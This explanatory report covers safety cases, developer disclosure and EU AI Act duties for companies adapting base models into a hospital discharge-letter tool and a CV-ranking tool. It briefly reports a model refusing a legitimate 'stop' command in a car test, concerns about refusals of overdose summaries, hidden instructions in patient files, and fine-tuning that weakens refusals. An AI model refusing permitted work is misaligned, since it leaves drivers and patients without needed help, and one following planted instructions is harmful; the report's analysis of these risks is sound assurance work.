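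The purpose-specific model argument covers a model that engineers have trained and tested for one task, using data they chose. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm the patient. The original model would have made such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The engineers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%. A reader can trace the reasoning from the clinical hazard through the training to the result.

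The discharge company can do this only in part, because it controls its fine-tuning data and any document search but not the training that produced the base model. Any document search also belongs in this part of the case.

That training falls under the general-purpose model argument. Its main claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. A developer might argue that the model cannot cause them, that controls would prevent them, that the model reliably behaves as intended, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. Existing arguments of this kind mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping to build a weapon, and ruling those out gives the hospital no reason to trust the model's medicine lists.

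In the BIG argument, the link between the two model arguments is optional because engineers train some models for one purpose from the start. A tool fine-tuned from a base model needs the link, but the link is the least developed part of the scheme. Habli and colleagues say that templates for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny, and they call for more case studies.

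### When the model is closed

The company behind the ranking tool has less to work with than the discharge company because its model is closed, so only the upstream developer can see the weights. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, extend the BIG argument to closed models in safety-critical uses, such as clinical chat assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. They warn that the way developers produce these models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which assume a specific setting.

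Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) then tried to write part of such a case in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They examined Talk2Drive, open-source software for controlling a car by voice. One program transcribes the driver's words, a language model chooses a command, and the car carries it out. They started from the hazard of delayed steering and divided their argument into two parts, one addressing the risk that the model doesn't do what the driver intends and the other the risk that it does so too late. They then spoke 30 commands to each of four models in a laptop test.

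GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, answered "Stop here please" with an apology and a refusal, while the three newer models chose to stop. Refusing a request can protect people in a chatbot, but it is dangerous when a car has to stop. Another failure began in the speech software, which passed Claude Opus 4.5 an empty transcript when the driver asked to slow down and move right. The model chose to move left. A simple rule that blocks commands without a transcript would have prevented this.

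Speed was also a problem. Three models averaged between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds from speech to command, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 103 seconds. Feakins and colleagues say their 30 commands show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. They marked parts of their safety argument as incomplete, including a monitor for misjudged commands, because it was unclear how such a monitor would work.

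ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, suggests several ways to keep a system's behaviour in line with human intent. A company that uses a closed model can test it with hostile inputs or give it written instructions, but using rewards in training to shape the model's behaviour is expensive and largely up to the upstream developer.

### Components assured out of context

When a supplier assures a car part as a safety element out of context, it analyses the part against written assumptions about the final design. For a motor, these might include a maximum temperature and how quickly the car will cut the power after a fault. Whoever installs the motor has to confirm each assumption, and repeat the relevant analysis if one does not hold. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends using assurance cases, a broader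 term that includes safety cases, to check that the manufacturer has considered how people will use the vehicle and that the supplier has considered how its part will fit into it.

McDermid and colleagues see a similarity between this procedure and upstream tests of a model. An upstream developer could also publish its assumptions, and even an incomplete list would be useful. Suppose it reported results for English text of up to 20 pages, with no untrusted material in the prompt and a person checking every output. The discharge company could confirm the language, the length and the human check. But patients' files include letters from outside the hospital, so the company could not confirm that the prompt was free of untrusted material, and it would know that it had to run its own tests for hidden instructions.

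The comparison is much weaker for the range of uses. Even the electric motor's few arrangements were hard to analyse, and a language model has far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

A motor can run at countless combinations of speed and load, but engineers can test some of them and use physics to predict the ones in between. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, because a small change in wording can change the answer. Fine-tuning makes the model even less like a motor, because the downstream developer changes the model after the supplier has tested it.

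Aviation is stricter about software. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. For base models, they suggest doing a full hazard analysis of representative applications. An upstream developer could do this for clinical summaries. The discharge company could then build on that analysis, but would still have to show that its wards resemble the developer's example.

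### A short safety case for the discharge tool

The top claim might be that letters doctors sign after using version 1.0 of the tool on two named medical wards are no more likely to harm patients than letters they write without it. This makes doctors' own error rate the baseline. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries and 12 in clinicians' summaries.

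The team then divides the top claim into narrower claims about particular hazards and about the model. The table shows where the evidence for each would come from.

| Claim | From the upstream developer | Produced locally | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines in signed letters are correct | Nothing specific to this task | Tests of software that compares drafts with the prescribing record; a trial with planted errors | How often the record itself is wrong |
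| Signed letters include necessary follow-up | General results on summarising long documents | Doctors' lists of actions, made before they see the letter | A reliable way to find omissions that nobody listed |
| The tool drafts letters for all patients, including after an overdose | A description of what the model should refuse | Runs on past admissions | A way to predict refusals in untested cases |
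| Fine-tuning has not introduced serious faults | The original weights and test results | A comparison of the base and adapted models | Results for rare kinds of patient |
| The base model has no hidden defect that affects letters | Documentation and known faults | Tests for suspected defects | The training data, and proof that nobody tampered with it |

The local evidence comes from both the company, which can compare the models, and the hospital, which has to arrange any trial with its own doctors.

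General accuracy figures cannot replace this work. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), models answering from memory had an accuracy of 73.5% and a high-risk error rate of 12.0%. With clean evidence, the figures were 94.1% and 2.6%. When standard retrieval software had to find the evidence, they were 76.0% and 9.6%. An upstream developer's report of only the clean-evidence result would be accurate but would mislead a hospital whose software sometimes selects the wrong notes.

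Hospitals can also gather evidence during use. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has the treating doctor assess each AI-written discharge document and record errors in seven categories, including omissions, contradictions and factual errors.

Missing evidence does not have to stop the project, but the hospital has to respond to each gap. It could narrow the top claim, for example by excluding patients from intensive care, whose prescriptions may be late, or it could add a safeguard outside the model. If neither is practical, it can record the gap as a remaining risk and name the person who accepts it.

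Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing doubts into the safety case as "defeaters". One defeater for the medicines claim is that doctors may stop checking medicines once software does it for them. The hospital could test this by planting errors that the software misses and seeing whether doctors catch them. The company has never seen the training data, so it cannot rule out that someone tampered with it, and that doubt stays in the case as a remaining risk.

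### Layers of protection

A safeguard outside the model can support a safety claim when the evidence about the model is insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "guards", relatively simple components that check a complicated one while it runs. A nuclear plant's protection system, for instance, can rely on a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow without a detailed model of the core. Guards work best when checking an answer is easier than producing it.

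Checking a list of medicines against a database is easy. Suppose tests have shown that at most 2% of medicine entries in the drafts are wrong, and that the checking software misses at most 2% of those errors. Suppose also that doctors correct 95% of the errors the software flags and half of those it misses. The table shows the worst case for 100,000 entries. The last row is for a system in which doctors cannot sign a letter until they have dealt with every flag, assuming this raises the share of flagged errors they correct from 95% to 99.5%.

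| Wrong entries | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |
| In the signed letter | 98 | 20 | 118 |
| In the signed letter, if doctors must deal with every flag | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The software fails to flag 40 errors in 100,000 entries. That rate of 1 in 2,500 meets the hospital's requirement of fewer than 1 in 1,000. To show a rate of 1 in 2,500 for the model alone, the hospital would need about 7,500 representative entries without an error. Showing that the model and the software each fail at most 1 time in 50 takes about 150 tests of each without a failure. But if each limit has 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold may be only 90%. For the combined rate to hold, the software also has to catch the model's real errors as well as it catches the errors in its test.

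The three failure rates should not be multiplied together, because a flag does not correct an error. Multiplying them (2% × 2% × 5%) would give only 2 errors in 100,000 signed entries, far fewer than 118. The software flagged most of the remaining errors, but the doctor let them through. Even perfect comparison software would leave 100 errors, so making doctors deal with every flag would help patients more than improving the software. But a new safeguard can also create a new hazard, because doctors may start to dismiss flags without reading them if the software raises too many false alarms.

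How well the doctor's check works also depends on which doctor does it. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one made-up detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed it, and the one who left it in had the least experience. One error is too few to estimate a rate, but it is a good reason to include junior doctors in the trial with planted errors.

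Missing follow-up actions are harder to catch, because no database lists everything a patient needs. A second AI system could look for them, but it might overlook the same ones as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that adding a different component usually makes a system safer, but say it is very difficult to show by how much. The hospital could instead ask doctors to enter the follow-up actions in a short form before they see the draft. Ordinary software could then check that every action appears in the letter. Filling in the form would take some of the time the tool saves.

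### Objections to safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, worry that AI developers may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the right ones, or fail to explain their claims to the public. The safety frameworks Bloomfield and Rushby examined concentrated on extreme risks and relied on methods such as red-teaming, which in their view provide very low confidence.

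Their account of aviation suggests that downstream developers have the harder job. They divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the environment to writing the assurance case. They report that inadequate safety requirements have caused modern aircraft accidents, but that none resulted from a failure to check that the software met its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Good requirements depend on knowledge of the setting, so the work most likely to go wrong falls to the company that adapts the model and the hospital that uses it.

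They propose a stricter kind of safety case. They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers, so they want whoever writes the case to look for contrary evidence and consider whether each result also fits the opposite claim. They accept a conclusion only if they cannot conceive of new information that would change it. The comparison software might meet this standard, but a large language model almost certainly could not, which is another reason to rely on the model as little as possible.

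In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues criticise the safety cases that researchers and AI companies have begun to write for the most advanced models. These mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers test too, but they can also point to decisions throughout development that reduced the risk. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover a system from its design to its retirement.

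The discharge company cannot do this for the base model because it took no part in the design. Either the upstream developer supplies that part of the safety case, or the company has to treat the model as an unreliable component and base its argument mainly on the safeguards around it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That describes good practice, but a company that wants to sell a product can still start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for support.

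One possible remedy is a "risk case", in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. McDermid and colleagues think this could have considerable merit for advanced AI. Habli co-wrote both papers, but Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical. They note that the UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. An opposing argument could still be useful to a hospital despite that history, and defeaters offer some of the same benefit within the safety case itself.

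An older objection is that safety cases turn into paperwork. Habli and colleagues note that the review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger. Reusable templates could make it worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* draws on 112 earlier studies to offer templates for claims, arguments and evidence. These could help a small company that has never written a safety case, but a general template may omit the hazards of a particular hospital ward, and staff who have filled in every box may stop looking for them. The paper partly addresses this problem by linking claims to current test results, so that the safety case changes when the system does.

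Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that hazard lists and similar documents are valuable for what people learn about a system while producing them. A reader cannot judge from the document alone how well that process went. He therefore urges great caution about using generative AI for such work. A language model could fill in a template convincingly without anyone at the company learning about the system's hazards.

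Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases are effective as regulation, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. A hospital can at least ask what writing the case led the discharge company to change. The engineers in the sepsis example changed how they trained their model. If the company cannot name a change to its data, its software or the patients it covers, the hospital should examine the case more closely before relying on it.

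## What model developers disclose, restrict and promise

The safety case for the discharge tool depended on information only the upstream developer could supply, such as a list of known faults and a description of the training data. A downstream developer may find some of this information in published reports, receive some because EU law requires its disclosure, and have to negotiate for the rest. The upstream developer also restricts how customers may use its model and makes them a few promises. Both the restrictions and the promises affect how far a product can rely on the model.

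### What the documents cover

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* lists system cards, model documentation, safety information and usage policies among the company's resources for customers.

Much of the testing behind such reports concerns misuse and severe risks, whereas a hospital or an employer needs different evidence. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes testing for deception, ways around the company's safeguards, unexpected capabilities, and misuse such as fraud or inciting violence. It also names outside testers, including the UK and US government institutes for AI testing. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance refers customers to the company's Preparedness Framework, which describes how OpenAI evaluates serious risks from advanced AI.

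| What the hospital or employer needs to know | Closest thing a developer may publish | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often a draft letter lists a wrong medicine | General tests of capability and risk | An error rate for this task |
| Whether the tool misjudges some groups of applicants | General tests for bias | Results for these jobs and CVs |
| Whether benchmark questions were in the training data | A summary of the training data | The measured overlap |
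| Whether the model will refuse to summarise an overdose | A list of prohibited uses and behaviours | How often it refuses legitimate clinical requests |
| Whether a new version is worse at the task | A log of changes | A comparison on the customer's own cases |

The upstream developer could fill the third gap itself. Filling the others requires local data, though the developer could make local testing easier by publishing its test prompts and describing where the model tends to fail.

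Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build systems on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be built into, the usage policy, the licence, the number of parameters and the maximum size of an input. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected and cleaned that data.

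Annex XII doesn't mention test results. Annex XI lists what the provider must document for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This includes methods for detecting bias in the training data and, for the most powerful models, evaluation results. The regulator can therefore ask for evidence that would be useful to the company behind the ranking tool, while the company has to rely on the general wording about capabilities and limitations.

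Most large developers meet these duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers should give downstream providers their items without waiting to be asked, and release the rest only when the AI Office requests it.

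A downstream company may still have to request the documentation. OpenAI's guidance tells customers to do this through an online form. Google has a contact page, *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, for downstream providers with questions about its own completed form. A small company that has never heard of the Code could build a product on a model without seeing either.

The discharge company may not have even this right. Article 53(2) exempts models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Public weights do not reveal the training data, although the exemption is based on the assumption that people can inspect an open model for themselves.

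### How much developers publish

The most systematic measure of public disclosure is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

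Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Information about use would help a downstream developer learn whether anyone else relies on the model for similar work and what went wrong. Companies disclosed more about their evaluations, but often too little for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, though such overlap can inflate benchmark scores.

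Developers that publish their models' weights differed widely in how much else they disclosed. In Stanford CRFM's own summary of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Alibaba, which makes the widely adapted Qwen models, scored 26. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

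The indicators on distribution and use account for most of the gap between US companies and the slightly lower-scoring companies from elsewhere, and for most of the small lead that signatories of the EU's Code had over other companies. Wan and colleagues cite fuller information about usage policies as an example. Knowing what a developer forbids is useful, but a hospital can learn little from it about how well the model performs permitted tasks.

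The average fell from 58 in 2024, but part of that drop may come from changes to the index. The researchers replaced many indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the decline is real, however, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

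The index also counts only public information. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and three other companies scored zero on basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture, but Annex XII requires providers to give some of those facts to downstream companies. A customer who asks may therefore learn more than the provider has published.

### Limits on use

Developers that offer a model through an API attach a usage policy, and some of its rules repeat the law. In its guidance, OpenAI tells customers not to use its services for practices that the AI Act prohibits, including inferring emotions in workplaces and schools unless a medical or safety exception applies. The company behind the ranking tool therefore could not add a feature that judged applicants' enthusiasm from a video interview.

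Other rules allow a use only on certain conditions. In October 2025, OpenAI barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that included employment and medicine. A doctor who corrects and signs each letter clearly provides that review. It is less clear whether recruiters who use the ranking tool do. They make the final choice, but if they never read past the first 30 names, no one has reviewed the remaining applicants. Reading a random sample of those applications would still leave most of them unreviewed.

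A usage policy is weak evidence in a safety case because it contains instructions for customers rather than findings about the model. It is mainly useful as a warning. If the policy excludes a use or attaches conditions to it, the downstream developer should find out why before going ahead.

Developers that let customers fine-tune through an API can also check the training data and the resulting model. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it screened customers' examples with its own content filter and with GPT-4. Such screening catches openly harmful data, but not the harmless examples that Wang, Hu and colleagues used to weaken refusals. It might also reject a medical customer's legitimate records of overdoses and self-harm.

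Testing the fine-tuned model is a better check because it measures behaviour directly. OpenAI and Microsoft have added such tests to their fine-tuning services and can block a model that fails. The tests cover harms the provider cares about, such as hateful or violent text, so a model could pass them and still be worse than the original at recognising that a medicine has been stopped.

Downloadable weights come with a licence instead of the API's terms. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets almost no limits and lets anyone modify and sell the software. Meta's licences for its Llama models prohibit certain uses, including the unlicensed practice of medicine.

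A negotiated licence can go much further. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, suggests terms that a developer could set for companies that modify its model. The modifier might have to report its changes promptly, accept audits, supply documentation, pay for updating the developer's regulatory disclosures, and cover any fine the developer received because of the modifier's breach. The licence could also restrict the kinds of fine-tuning allowed. Such terms might work between two companies that know each other, but they are hardly practical for a public download, where a developer would have tens of thousands of modifiers to audit and no list of who they are.

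| Control | Model behind an API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | The developer can monitor use and suspend a customer | The licence may still apply, but breaches are hard to detect |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The developer can run them for every customer | Whoever runs the model decides whether to have any |
| Checks on fine-tuning | The developer can screen data and block a model | The developer has no way to impose them |
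| Corrections | The developer can apply them for everyone | Each holder has to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Once the weights are released, nobody upstream will catch the discharge company's mistakes. If the developer tested its model with filters running, the company has to find out whether the download includes them. If it doesn't, the published results describe a better-protected system than the one on the hospital's servers.

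### Notice, incidents and warranties

The most useful promise a developer can make to an API customer is to give notice before retiring a version. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is enough time to rerun automated tests, but not to repeat a ten-week user trial like Stanford's. The ranking company would do better to keep its test cases ready and start testing the replacement model as soon as it is available. Notice is of limited use to a customer who can't find out what changed, so the transparency index also checks whether a developer publishes its version policy and a change log.

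Customers also need someone to contact when something goes wrong. OpenAI's guidance gives an encrypted route for reporting security incidents, and its EU form takes documentation requests, other customer questions about the AI Act and copyright complaints. Suppose the ranking company notices that the model has begun to overlook licences listed at the end of a CV. The fault isn't a security incident or a copyright matter, so the report would probably go through ordinary customer support, even though it might affect every other recruitment tool built on the model.

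Developers promise very little about whether the model's output is correct. Software under Apache 2.0 comes "as is", without a warranty that it is fit for any purpose. OpenAI's guidance makes customers responsible for assessing and meeting their own legal obligations. This is partly reasonable, because a developer that doesn't know how the model will be used cannot guarantee the result. The hospital can ask the discharge company for a warranty on the finished tool, but the company would have no similar promise from its own supplier.

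### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

The EU AI Act uses contracts to address some of these gaps. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies part of it to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act lists software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so this provision matters to the ranking company.

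In March 2026, the European Parliament's negotiators wanted to strengthen the provision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported that they had provisionally agreed to extend duties of cooperation to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The extension is now law, at least in substance. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 25*, dated 27 July 2026, lists "AI model" among the things a supplier might provide, which covers general-purpose models.

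This clarified the law more than it changed it. The earlier text already covered "components", and its exception for free and open-source suppliers did not apply to general-purpose models. It still does not, so the supplier of an open general-purpose model may be exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53 but still fall under Article 25(4). Article 25 itself contains no penalties.

The amendments also added detail to Article 25(2), which applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank applicants. The original provider must now supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and "failure modes", and give targeted access for testing. This list does not apply to companies that supply only a model. A system provider can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed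 into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such list, so the company ranking applicants would have to negotiate each item.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests what suppliers might share for each duty of a provider of a high-risk AI system. The table applies some of these suggestions to the ranking tool.

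| Duty of the high-risk provider | What the model's supplier might share | How the ranking company could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | Intended purpose, risks found, scope of testing | To see whether anyone has tested the model on CVs |
| Govern data (Article 10) | Type of training data, quality checks, results of bias tests | To investigate a difference in scores between groups |
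| Keep records (Article 12) | Logs created by the supplier's service | To reconstruct a disputed score |
| Ensure accuracy (Article 15) | Average performance, how it varies, what makes it worse | To choose difficult CVs for its own tests |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Incidents in other systems built on the model | To look for the same fault before it harms an applicant |

Schnurr says that the supplier should tell the provider about updates and newly found faults without being asked, because the provider may not know there is anything to ask about. The provider should request any information it needs about a particular use. Schnurr also wants information about incidents to go back to the supplier whose model helped cause them.

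Many products involve more than two companies. Suppose the ranking company reaches the model through a cloud service and has no contract with the model's developer. Article 25(4) refers only to an agreement between the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system, which on its face means the provider needs a separate agreement with every supplier. Schnurr considers this unworkable when the provider may not know who all the suppliers are. He proposes that each company deal with its direct supplier, which would then obtain what it needs from its own supplier. This is more practical, but the law contains little about agreements between suppliers, and a request could stop at any company whose contract does not require it to answer.

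### The dispute over fuller disclosure

The argument for fuller disclosure is that downstream developers need it to do their job. Schnurr cites several observers who conclude that providers of high-risk systems cannot fully comply with the Act on their own when many companies contribute to the product. Testing the finished system reveals a good deal, but it may not show what triggers a failure, and it can't show that another customer recently found a serious fault. Schnurr argues that suppliers should, at a minimum, share any information that is relevant to compliance and that the provider could not reasonably obtain itself.

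Suppliers object that source code, internal documents and model weights may be trade secrets, and that even performance figures can help a competitor. They also object that details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, that answering questions costs money, and that many broad requests could delay the answers to important ones. Schnurr adds that suppliers who find the duty too uncertain or too heavy may refuse to serve high-risk uses, which would be a particular loss in fields such as medicine.

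The objection that answering customers' questions costs too much is strongest when each customer asks separately. If each of the 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's OpenAI service in 2023 had asked one question that took an hour to answer, answering them would have taken about ten people a year. Publishing one good answer would take far less work, so the objection is partly an argument for publishing more.

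Schnurr proposes that the sensitivity of information determine who can see it. Suppliers would publish general facts, share performance results and test methods with individual customers under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Buyers could ask for more information about components that have a greater effect on the finished system's risks. A base model would therefore justify extensive questions, because the discharge tool and the ranking tool both depend on it for nearly all the text they produce.

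The third channel can keep customers from learning about faults they need to test for. An independent reviewer could confirm that a supplier tests its model carefully, and the hospital could cite that in its safety case. But if the reviewer learned that the model often misreads tables and had to keep this secret, the discharge company would not know to test tables. Schnurr also notes that Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator instead of the customer.

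His proposal to limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system is more contentious. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. This would protect a company whose search engine or mapping service ends up in a product it doesn't know about. It would also exclude many developers of open models, because someone who downloads a model seldom has a contract with its developer about a particular product. If the law classes the discharge tool as high-risk, its maker could have the full duties of a provider but no right to ask its most important supplier for information.

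According to CERRE, members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft provided support or input for the series in which the paper appeared, but bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft sells access to models, so it would benefit from a narrow duty, but Booking.com mostly builds on other companies' technology and might want a broader one. The argument about unknown uses is sound regardless of who supports it, but it is weaker for a base model than for a mapping service, because developers release base models so that others will build on them.

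Much of the information a downstream developer needs is not very sensitive. The length of the longest document tested, or a warning that accuracy falls on scanned text, would reveal little to a competitor or an attacker. Suppliers have better reasons to withhold training data and details of unfixed security flaws. The AI Office could sensibly start by including known limitations and tested conditions in the voluntary contract terms that Article 25(4) allows it to recommend.

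### The Commission's first requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It says it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer. If that isn't enough, it can demand information, test the model, require changes, restrict or withdraw the model, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

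The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

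The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia. A week later, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations.

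Virkkunen's account did not mention the documentation that downstream developers receive. The focus of the requests is understandable, since they followed several widely reported security incidents at AI companies. But it means that the duty to provide this documentation, which is the duty most useful to the ranking company, has had little visible enforcement.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build systems on a model report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including a failure to supply the required information. A complaint must give reasons and, where possible, evidence. It can't be anonymous, which may deter a small company that depends on the supplier. The channel doesn't cover Article 25, so a company whose supplier refuses to sign a written agreement would have to complain elsewhere.

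## Who counts as the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers, so an organisation that adapts a base model needs to know whether it is one. The Act regulates models and systems separately, and the organisation can be the provider of a model, a system built on it, both or neither. Whether it provides the model depends mainly on how much training it has done, and whether it provides a high-risk system depends on what the system is for. The company behind the ranking tool will have to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems even though it has done no training. The discharge company has changed its model's weights but may have few duties under the Act.

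### When a modified model has a new provider

The upstream developer is normally the model's provider. According to the Act's preamble, someone else can fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

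Such changes are hard to measure, so the Commission uses compute as an indicator. Compute is the number of floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. If the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model, the modifier counts as a provider. A common rule of thumb gives the compute for training all of a model's weights:

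compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights during training takes about four more.

Suppose the discharge tool's base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The discharge company then fine-tunes all of the model's weights on 100 million tokens, enough for 20,000 patients at 5,000 tokens each.

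| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The threshold is 50,000 times the compute the company used. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the company can compare tokens alone. It would cross the threshold only after training on 5 trillion tokens, equivalent to the records of a billion patients. Each extra pass through the data adds to the total, but ten passes would still use only 1/5,000 of the threshold compute. Low-rank fine-tuning uses less compute, so the company would be even further below the threshold.

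Developers often keep their training compute secret. A modifier that cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵.

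Since most models in each category exceed these minimums, the fixed threshold is usually lower, and therefore stricter, than the true one. In the example it is about a seventh of the true threshold, but still nearly 7,000 times the compute the discharge company used. An upstream developer's secrecy will therefore matter only to a company that does a lot of training, such as one that continues pre-training on trillions of tokens in another language. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

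It can also be unclear who has modified the model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through an API. The European Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor, so a customer who supplies examples but never receives the weights might not count as the modifier. If the upstream developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is part of its own model's lifecycle, and the developer has to keep the documentation up to date.

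A company can become a model's provider without doing any training. This happens when an upstream developer offers a model only outside the EU and has clearly ruled out its use in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. The second company then counts as the model's provider and would have to document training that it took no part in. Any company that builds on a foreign model should therefore check whether the licence rules out use in the EU.

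### What a new model provider has to do

For most models, the modifier's duties cover only its own changes. It has to document the modification, including any new training data, for the AI Office and for companies that build on the result. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, both limited to the data it added. A modifier outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases the new model under a free and open-source licence that meets the Commission's conditions is exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright and summary duties.

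The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks.

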